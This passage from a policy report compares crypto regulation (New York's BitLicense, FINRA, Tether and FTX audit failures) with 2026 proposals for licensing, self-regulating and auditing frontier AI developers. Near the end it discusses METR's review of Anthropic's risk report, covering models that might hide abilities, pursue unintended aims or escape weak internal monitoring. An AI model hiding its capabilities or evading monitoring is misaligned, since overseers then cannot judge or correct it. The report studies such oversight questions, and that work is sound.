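The comparison suggests that Japan's rules worked, but it is only one case. FTX had owned the Japanese exchange for seven months, and the previous owners had built its wallets, so FTX may just not yet have moved the tokens. Customers also had to wait three months despite the licence. FTX had a financial licence in Australia too, obtained by buying a company that held one, but thousands of Australian customers were still among the unpaid creditors. Unlike the Japanese licence, the Australian one did not require the exchange to keep customers' tokens separate.

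A licence also protects customers only while their assets stay with the licensed company. Gemini, a crypto firm under the same New York regulator, ran a programme called Earn that passed customers' tokens to an unregulated lender. The lender froze withdrawals in November 2022, and more than 200,000 people waited about 18 months to get their tokens back.

### What the BitLicense cost

Kraken, Bitfinex, ShapeShift and several other companies stopped serving New Yorkers in the summer of 2015 instead of applying for a BitLicense. The exchange Bitstamp put the cost of its application at about $100,000, which a large exchange could afford but a start-up with four employees often could not. By January 2017 New York's Department of Financial Services had granted only three BitLicenses, to Circle, a Ripple subsidiary and Coinbase. In 2020 it made entry easier by offering newcomers a conditional licence,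 but they had to work with an established competitor that it had already approved.

New Yorkers had fewer exchanges to choose from, but FTX never got permission to operate in the state.

A licence did not ensure that a company kept following the rules. In January 2023, Coinbase agreed to pay New York a $50 million penalty. The state's financial regulator had found that by late 2021, almost five years after Coinbase got its licence, the company had a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about possibly suspicious transactions.

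### What would an AI licence certify?

A crypto examiner can compare the tokens in a wallet with the total on customers' statements. For a frontier developer, the closest equivalents are checks on how the company guards its weights, who has access to them, whether it records incidents, and who has the authority to stop a release. A regulator could do all of these checks today. But a well-run company can still build a model that helps someone make a weapon, so the licence would also need to require a test of the model.

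*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early proposal, suggested that a developer might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. The authors thought that only the riskiest AI work would justify this, and that good enough tests did not yet exist. Several of the 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would have needed such licences.

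A regulator knows most about a model just before release, when it can test the finished product. But by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and a thief could already have copied the weights. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought developers might also need a licence to develop a model. They point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before a test flight, and to American laboratories, which must register with the government before they handle certain dangerous pathogens. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator would have to base a development licence on the company's security and plans. A third option would be to require a test after training but before the developer uses the model for its own research.

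The right moment for approval also depends on how the developer will release the model. A regulator can reverse a mistaken approval of a hosted model, but revoking approval of an open-weight model would not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### An order that denies being a licence

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a review before release for one kind of risk, cyberattacks. It requires officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.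 The order does not limit how long these partners can have the model before the public does.

The order also says that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, or if officials define covered models too narrowly or review them too briefly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* sees more promise in the order, arguing that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities is what a mandatory regime would need. The benchmark would first have to expand considerably, since it does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

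OpenAI went through a version of this process before officials had finished designing it. On 26 June, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the government had asked for the limited start and that OpenAI had told officials which companies were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 companies. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not under limits this strict. It accepted them as the fastest way to a broad launch, while objecting that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for general release.

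The administration announced in early August that the framework was complete, but would not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes worries in the industry that companies which had not seen the framework might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

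Protect Democracy, a watchdog group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in September. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, citing national security among other grounds. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index that came with the refusal lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, from June to September, are messages to AI developers that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. In August Constantin had reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, so either the framework's status had changed or the earlier account was wrong.

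### Is it a licence in practice?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government already licenses AI developers in practice. The centre, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, accepts that no single step created a licence. But it points out that the government now sets the standard, helps decide who gets a model early, and has told a developer when it may release one to the public. OpenAI had also just seen the government act against Anthropic. The centre concludes that every developer that might refuse to comply faces the threat of export controls, though it allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

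The administration says it is cooperating with companies, not commanding them. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the White House contrasted its work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with President Biden's top-down approach. The order does not penalise a developer that declines to take part, and OpenAI got its broad launch within two weeks. The administration is right that the order is not legally a licence. Just Security adds that the president would have needed a statute to create a mandatory one.

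The evidence from practice favours the critics, at least for the summer of 2026. The order against Anthropic was a licence requirement under export law. Two weeks later, OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request. Many banks had likewise backed away from crypto without a formal ban. The public record is too limited to show whether a developer has since refused a request and released its model anyway. One clear case would weaken the critics' argument considerably.

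The system lacks most of the protections that applicants for a crypto licence have. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but wants the government to publish which abilities trigger a review, how long it can last, how officials choose the partners, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn afterwards.

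Crypto laws already set deadlines for deciding licence applications. Under MiCA, an authority has 40 working days to decide on a complete application. Under the GENIUS Act, a federal regulator has 120 days, and if it misses that deadline, the application counts as approved. A company that the regulator rejects under the Act gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing.

The usual reason for secrecy is that a developer who knew the exact benchmark could train a model to pass it, and a hostile state could learn what American officials fear most. That justifies hiding the test questions, but not the deadline or the right of appeal. De Mooy notes that encryption export rules long used public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

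She also wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to block it. That seems sensible for hosted models. But if an overworked agency missed its deadline on an open-weight model, the developer could release weights that nobody can recall. A safer rule for those models might be to extend the review automatically and let the developer challenge the delay in court.

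Open-weight models may be outside the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as a review of models whose developers do not release their code to the public. If that is right, the government is not checking open-weight models, even though those are the ones it could not get switched off.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

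Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go well beyond the June order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based in developers' offices, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait would address internal use, which the June order does not cover. He opposes a general pause. Anthropic had already proposed in June that the government test models the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

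David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company is using regulation to protect itself from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he made the same charge in August. Sacks has also opposed restrictions from his own side. In June, he warned that limiting access to the most advanced American models would put the president's AI strategy at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

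The BitLicense partly supports Sacks, since it reduced competition and left the first few licence holders with much of the New York market. But a $100,000 application could put a crypto start-up out of business, whereas even $10 million of testing would add only about 7 per cent to the cost of a $140 million training run. At the frontier, the need for chips keeps out far more competitors than licensing paperwork would. The burden would fall hardest on a developer just behind the leaders that gives its weights away and has little revenue to pay for compliance. A high threshold could exempt most such companies, but it might also exempt some dangerous models.

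Companies could capture an AI licence more easily by shaping the test. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that it specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how a model's danger would be measured, or by whom. A secret framework makes this worse, because outsiders cannot see whose advice officials took. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The administration's preferred alternative to a licence can therefore favour big companies too.

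### Supervisors who stay

Amodei's evaluators inside the labs would resemble bank examiners more than licensing officials. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working on each of the eight largest American banking groups. Such teams question managers, read internal reports (some daily) and can demand almost any document. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues for a similar arrangement for AI, with supervisors who could delay a model, order changes to it or have it withdrawn.

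Coinbase's backlog built up after the company got its licence, so a check before licensing is not enough. An AI developer changes faster than an exchange. It retrains models after release, gives them new tools and uses its best ones internally before any outsider sees them. A company can also prepare for a test if it knows when the test will come, so a supervisor who can ask for anything at any time is harder to fool.

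Supervision on this scale is expensive, but there are few companies to supervise. If five to ten American firms work at the frontier, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, a team of 20 for each would require 100 to 200 people. Recruitment might be harder than funding, because these supervisors would need skills for which developers pay very high salaries. The supervisors would also lack agreed measures of risk, such as the capital ratios that bank examiners use. They could start by examining how a developer manages risk, for example whether its managers ever act on a bad test result, and look more closely at the models when the answers are unconvincing.

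Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook, or hope to work there. Banking agencies have tried to limit this by moving staff between banks, making them wait before joining a firm they supervised, and examining the same issue at several banks at once. These measures do not guarantee good judgement, as Silvergate's examiners showed.

Bank supervision is also secretive, and an AI supervisor with the same discretion could secretly pressure a developer that had angered the White House. Congress could keep routine examinations confidential but reduce that danger by requiring any order to delay or withdraw a model to be in writing, give reasons, and be open to challenge in court.

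## Should AI developers police one another under government supervision?

People who can test a frontier model earn far more at a developer than they would in government. One way round this is to make the industry fund and help run its own regulator, called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). An SRO writes and enforces binding rules for its members, supervised by a government agency that has the final say. Google, the US Treasury secretary and others proposed one for AI in 2026, and two countries had already tried the idea for crypto.

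### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

Most of the AI proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit company that regulates American stockbrokers. By its own count, FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join, so expulsion usually puts it out of business. Members fund FINRA through fees. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget (FINRA, 2026), which gives it less reason to fine firms to cover its costs.

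FINRA writes its own rulebook and sends examiners into firms. It has to file rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also add or delete FINRA rules. A broker who contests a penalty gets a hearing before a FINRA panel and can then appeal, first within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

### Two attempts in crypto

In October 2022 Timothy Massad, a former chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the Harvard law professor Howell Jackson proposed an SRO for American crypto exchanges. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures and other derivatives, would supervise it jointly. Exchanges would follow one set of rules on matters such as custody and conflicts of interest, so nobody would first have to decide which tokens were securities. The industry would fund the SRO, and Massad and Jackson thought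 the agencies could begin without a new law. Neither agency took up the idea, and the SEC maintained that exchanges should register under existing law.

Japan's 16 registered crypto exchanges formed a self-regulatory association in 2018, a few months after the Coincheck theft. The Financial Services Agency recognised it that October, which allowed it to write rules for its members and penalise them. Exchanges don't have to join, but since 2020 the agency can refuse to register a non-member unless its internal rules match the association's. The association capped customers' borrowing for trading at four times their deposit and reviewed each new token before a member could list it. The government later lowered the borrowing cap to two times the deposit.

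The Financial Times reported that by 2022 agency officials had criticised the association for its slow work on money-laundering rules, and that they could not tell how its board reached decisions or what its directors were responsible for. Token reviews often took six months or more, until the association let members list 18 widely traded tokens without a full review. Slow token reviews may have protected some customers, but it is hard to see a similar benefit in late money-laundering rules. Officials in Japan had to press the industry's experts to work faster, although supporters of SROs usually promise that such experts will write rules faster than officials can.

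### From an article to a stalled order

In an April 2026 Lawfare article, Mark Thomas, who has worked at the Office of Management and Budget, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI. Google published its own version in June. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

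Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July. He wanted the body to have independent technical experts on its board, industry funding, and help from US national laboratories in designing the tests. It could also slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, both praised the plan.

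Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. The report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes the proposal as an attempt to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and developers frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions in June. It was unclear what tests the plan would require, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

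A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that it had stalled. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the order did not win enough internal support. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been planning their own body, without a government supervisor.

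### Thomas's design, followed through one model

The other plans left out most of the details that decide whether such a body works. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) supplies many of them. Any company that maintains a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more would have to join the SRO and could vote for the industry's seats on the board. The government supervisor, not the members, would update this rough threshold and eventually replace it with a test of models' abilities. The supervisor could also designate as a member any company that had arranged its business to stay below the threshold.

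The company may not use the model, even internally, until it passes safety tests. The SRO's technical staff write the tests, and separate enforcement staff run them and audit how the company chose its data and trained the model. If the staff find a violation and the company disagrees, they first try to agree on a remedy. If they can't, the case goes to a formal hearing, with appeals to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. The SRO could order extra tests or closer monitoring. The supervisor would handle the worst cases, where the penalty might be a large fine or the suspension of a model already in use.

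Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Thomas wants people with good judgement and experience of challenging companies, more like activist investors than eminent scientists. Their terms would be longer than four years, and only the board could remove them.

The supervisor would be built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models. Every SRO rule would need its approval. It could also set a deadline for the SRO to write a rule on a particular subject, and write its own if the SRO's was late or inadequate. That power might have helped in Japan, where the agency could complain about delays but still had to wait.

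Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. A levy on compute providers would pay for them, and the providers would pass it on to their customers. A staff of 200 would cost about $200 million a year, which is 0.2 per cent of $100 billion in annual compute sales. Google trains its models on its own chips, so the levy would have to cover compute that a company uses itself as well as compute it sells.

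Open-weight models would fall under the supervisor's rules instead of the SRO's. The supervisor would test them at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. A business could deploy only a registered model, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. The state could then compel the business deploying the model even when the developer is in China. The rules would do little about a person who downloads a model and runs it privately, and Thomas concedes that they would reach companies better than individuals.

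### Five members instead of 3,200

A single brokerage has little influence over FINRA, which has thousands of members. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), firms also vote only for candidates from their own size category, so small brokerages have some seats of their own. An AI body might have five to ten American members, and three or four of them could control the industry's seats. These companies are also not fully independent of one another, since Google owns part of Anthropic.

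Thomas thinks rivalry would help, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and somebody always gains from enforcing it. That is plausible for a rule such as one about publishing weights, which a company that sells only hosted access would support. It is less plausible when all the members share the burden. Every developer wants to use its newest model in its own research as soon as possible, so none would gain much by insisting on a long wait.

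The independent majority is the stronger protection, but Thomas also wants each new independent governor to win the votes of a majority of the industry governors. This requirement is meant to find people whom developers respect, but it also lets developers block anyone they expect to be strict. A board chosen this way could become timid without anyone breaking a rule.

FINRA's history shows why the majority matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular stocks. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor ran Nasdaq and was supposed to police the dealers. In 1996 the SEC found that it had failed to do so and that the dealers had undue influence over it. The SEC ordered it to bring more outsiders into its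 governance. Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because the prices were public, but outsiders can't see an AI developer's internal tests.

FINRA now wants to loosen this protection. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that in November FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared when it gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that SEC oversight and independent hearings would remain. This is a fair point about brokers, but an AI body would start with the conflict that FINRA says it has left behind, because its members would write the tests for their own products.

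Industry money raises a similar concern. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but would use only outside money to fund decisions about what counts as "safe". Thomas's levy is better than direct fees in one respect, since the payers could not withhold it. But the largest compute providers are Google, which is a developer, and Amazon and Microsoft, which have invested in developers.

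Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepts a narrow role for an SRO but argues that it cannot replace a broader public framework. He also warns against a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. Thomas responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that a government agency could in theory have the same advantages as an SRO, but that Congress has never provided them. He overstates this a little, since the OCC charges the banks it supervises for its work and sets its own pay scale. But the OCC does not pay anyone $1 million, and the ability to offer such salaries may be the advantage that matters most for AI testing.

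### Nothing like a capital requirement

A brokerage that holds customers' money must have at least $250,000 in net capital, which is roughly its easily sold assets minus its debts. An examiner can calculate this from the firm's books, and two examiners should get about the same answer. Finance already had many such measures before anyone suggested a FINRA for AI.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A test stops distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly full marks. Developers often report a score without saying how uncertain it is. Because developers keep changing their models after release, a certificate can go out of date even if the product's name stays the same.

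One argument for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is that somebody has to keep revising the tests, and the people best able to do it mostly work for developers. But the SRO's members would then be inventing the standard as well as enforcing it. FINRA's examiners can catch a firm that is short of capital even if they are friendly with its managers. Friendly examiners can do more harm when the measure itself is a matter of judgement.

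Secrecy makes outside checks even harder, a problem that brokers' examiners have never faced to the same degree. A test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and officials would want to classify that finding. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

### How much power may a private body have?

FINRA can end a business by expelling it, whereas a private club's expulsions do less harm and courts rarely interfere with them. An AI body that could stop a company releasing models would have power similar to FINRA's. The Constitution limits how much of this power Congress can give to private parties, and courts have generally accepted private regulators only where a public agency keeps ultimate authority.

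In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An appeals court raised a related objection in 2022, when it ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over the rules of a private horse racing authority that Congress had created. Congress responded by letting the commission change the rules. The government supervisor in Thomas's proposal would have that power from the start. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, a conclusion the *Alpine* court did not reach.

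The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an essay with a subtler criticism in August 2026. In the 1930s the SEC was supposed to leave most regulation to the exchanges and hold its own powers in reserve, which its chairman William O. Douglas compared to keeping a shotgun behind the door. Self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC far more control. The essay argues that a self-regulatory body for AI would also come under closer government control. It argues that the body would be unconstitutional if loosely supervised, but that tight supervision would bring the approvals and delays it was meant to avoid.

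The essay proposes several smaller private bodies, each overseen by an agency that knows its subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would write and run tests, but an agency would either make any decision to block a model or quickly review it before it took effect.

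Keeping the power to block in government hands seems right and would require little change to Thomas's plan. Splitting up the tests is more doubtful. The same model can help with both malicious software and a pathogen, so its developer would have to satisfy two bodies that use different methods. No existing agency is an obvious choice to test for loss of control. And if developers could choose among competing testers, they might choose lenient ones, which is why the Cato essay itself proposes a common federal minimum.

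### A supervisor the president can fire

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court allowed presidents to remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that no supervisor in any department can be safe from politics any more. He proposes making the SRO's board independent instead, with members the president could not dismiss.

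That protects the governors' jobs better than their decisions. Under his plan, the supervisor could veto new governors, reject the budget and replace rules it considered inadequate. A president who disliked a developer could press the supervisor to use these powers against it. Congress could not simply remove them, because courts may require a public agency to have such powers before a private body can regulate anyone.

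Thomas would limit the damage by restricting the supervisor's changes to listed subjects, requiring public comment and written reasons, and letting courts settle disputes. These limits would not make the body independent in the way the Federal Reserve has traditionally been, but they would still be a considerable improvement for a company in Anthropic's position in June 2026.

### What the companies can do alone

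OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. The newspaper reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undecided.

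Without a government supervisor, a group of AI developers policing one another would not be a self-regulatory organization like FINRA. A member that disliked a ruling could leave and go on releasing models. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking it, even if they do so for safety reasons. Thomas suggests a temporary fix under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and shield them from antitrust claims. The government could then buy AI only from developers that met the approved standards.

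*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different incentive for developers to join. Government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer certified by one of them would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause with its models. A small company with few assets has less to lose in court, so it would have less reason to join, even if its model were just as dangerous.

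## Did disclosure and audits reveal the danger in crypto, and can they in AI?

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would certify auditors, and Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028. These audits are useful only if an outside inspector can find out how dangerous an AI company's models are. Securities law in the United States similarly relies on outsiders being able to judge the risk of an investment. A company may sell shares in almost any business, however risky, as long as it tells buyers the important facts. Investors then price the risk themselves, so a company that reveals large debts gets less for its shares. If a company hides its debts, the SEC and the investors who lost money can sue.

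For disclosure to work, somebody must be able to check the facts and readers must be able to act on them. Disclosure failed several times in crypto, even though crypto looked promising on both counts. The main facts were how much a company held and owed, and customers could withdraw their money if they disliked what they learned.

### The dollars behind Tether

Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin, and for years it promised that it held a dollar for every token. After an investigation, New York's attorney general settled with the company in February 2021. She found that Tether had lost access to banks in 2017, and that by September of that year it had about 442 million tokens in circulation but only about $61 million in its own account. Bitfinex, an exchange under the same management, held most of the rest in its account. On 15 September, the day an accounting firm was to check the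 reserves, Bitfinex moved $382 million into a new Tether account. The firm confirmed the balance, and Tether published the result.

In November 2018 Tether published a letter from a bank confirming that the company had full reserves. The next day Tether began moving hundreds of millions of dollars to Bitfinex, which had lost access to much of its money.

The CFTC found that Tether held enough ordinary currency to back its tokens on only 27.6 per cent of the days in a 26-month period between 2016 and 2018. Tether had also promised regular professional audits but never completed one. Tether and Bitfinex jointly paid New York $18.5 million, and in October 2021 Tether agreed to pay the CFTC $41 million. It admitted no wrongdoing in either case. Tether's claim that its tokens were fully backed lasted so long partly because USDT did not collapse. Holders who could still sell a token for about a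 dollar had little reason to investigate.

New York's settlement also required Tether to publish a breakdown of its reserves every quarter. The first, in May 2021, showed that about 3 per cent of the reserves were cash and about half were commercial paper, meaning short-term loans to companies. Critics asked which companies had borrowed the money. Tether did not tell them, but by October 2022 it had replaced all the commercial paper, mostly with US Treasury bills. Disclosure seems to have done some good here, once a state had required it and specified what the company had to reveal.

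### FTX's clean accounts

The accounting firm Prager Metis audited and approved the 2020 and 2021 accounts of FTX's offshore exchange. FTX used the audits to reassure investors, although it had been lending customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that its founder also owned. The SEC found that Prager Metis had not properly assessed whether it had the skill and staff to audit FTX, and had not understood the risk in FTX's relationship with Alameda. In September 2024 Prager Metis agreed to pay $745,000 to settle the SEC's case over the audits, without admitting or denying the findings.

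Prager Metis failed at a job that accountants know how to do, and a competent auditor could probably have found the problem. The loans to Alameda existed, and someone who compared what FTX owed its customers with what it held would have seen a gap.

### An insolvent exchange that passes its check

After FTX collapsed, other exchanges tried to reassure customers with "proof of reserves". An exchange shows that it controls certain wallets, for example by signing a message with their private keys, and anyone can look up the balances on the blockchain. Better versions also cover what the exchange owes its customers. It combines all customer balances into a single published code, and each customer can check that the total includes their own balance without seeing anyone else's.

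Suppose an exchange owes its customers $1 billion but has lost some of their tokens and holds only $800 million. The day before a check of its reserves, it borrows $250 million of tokens from a friendly trading firm, and it returns them the day after the check.

| | Before the loan | Day of the check | After repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in its wallets | $800m | $1,050m | $800m |
| Debt to customers | $1,000m | $1,000m | $1,000m |
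| Debt to the trading firm | $0 | $250m | $0 |
| Actual shortfall | $200m | $200m | $200m |

On the day of the check, the exchange can truthfully announce that it holds 105 per cent of what it owes customers, and every customer who looks will find their balance in the total. But the exchange is $200 million short throughout, because the loan added as much to its debts as to its assets. If all the customers tried to withdraw their money the following week, the exchange could pay only four-fifths of what it owed them. Bitfinex's transfer to Tether in 2017 had much the same effect.

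The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed American companies, warned in March 2023 that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits and give investors no meaningful assurance. The accounting firm Mazars had produced one for Binance in December 2022 and stopped producing them for all crypto companies later that month.

The GENIUS Act, the 2025 stablecoin law, addresses most of these tricks. An issuer must publish the number of its tokens and the composition of its reserves every month. A registered accounting firm must examine each report, and executives who knowingly certify a false one face prison. The limits on what counts as a reserve also leave little room to dispute its value. An issuer with more than $50 billion of tokens must publish audited annual accounts that disclose its dealings with related companies, the kind of dealings that Tether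 and FTX both hid. The monthly figures still show reserves only at month-end, but the issuer must hold full reserves every day, and supervisors can check on any day.

### What AI developers must publish

Three American states have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers, and the EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. The state laws are very similar (DLA Piper, 2026). Each requires a developer to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risks" and a transparency report on its models, and to send officials its risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. California's law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a rule that closely resembles securities law.

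| | Public documents | Reports to officials | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Safety framework and transparency reports | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent; summaries of risk assessments | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework and transparency reports | Incidents within 72 hours; risk assessments | None required |
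| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report | Incidents, risk assessments and the audit | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice (since August 2025) | Summaries, where needed to limit the risk | Full framework and model reports; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

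The EU's code gives officials the most information and the public the least. The Commission's AI Office receives a full report on each covered model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. New York gave oversight of its law to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that issues BitLicenses.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. These requirements would have excluded a firm as unprepared as Prager Metis. But the auditor's job is to check whether the developer complied with the law and has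 good internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer could write an undemanding one, follow it, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

Employees may know about problems that a company has kept from its auditor. California protects employees who report serious dangers. Illinois goes further and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

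### METR's review of Anthropic

No audit under the Illinois law has taken place yet, but outsiders have already reviewed a developer's safety claims. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July, including some it had not released. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low.

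METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, read the internal version and published its opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but for a different reason. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

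The reason a model is safe matters because it could soon stop applying. If training gave the model good aims, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too, but an argument that rests on the model's inability to do much damage gets weaker with each new model. Three months had already passed between the date the report covers and METR's review.

The public also saw less evidence than METR did. Anthropic left some examples out of the published report, and those examples led the reviewers to think its monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's report and had no wider access to the company.

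METR had much more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told the public that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall effect might plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

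This time Anthropic did redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, and arguably a safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redaction means readers have to trust METR's judgement. Stablecoin issuers don't have this problem, because rivals learn nothing useful from the size of their Treasury holdings.

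### Counting and inferring

An accountant can check a $1 billion reserve by asking the bank that holds it for the balance, but nobody can look up a model's abilities or aims this way. Even with full access to a model's weights, researchers cannot yet understand most of what the weights do, so evaluators mostly give the model tasks and draw conclusions from how it performs.

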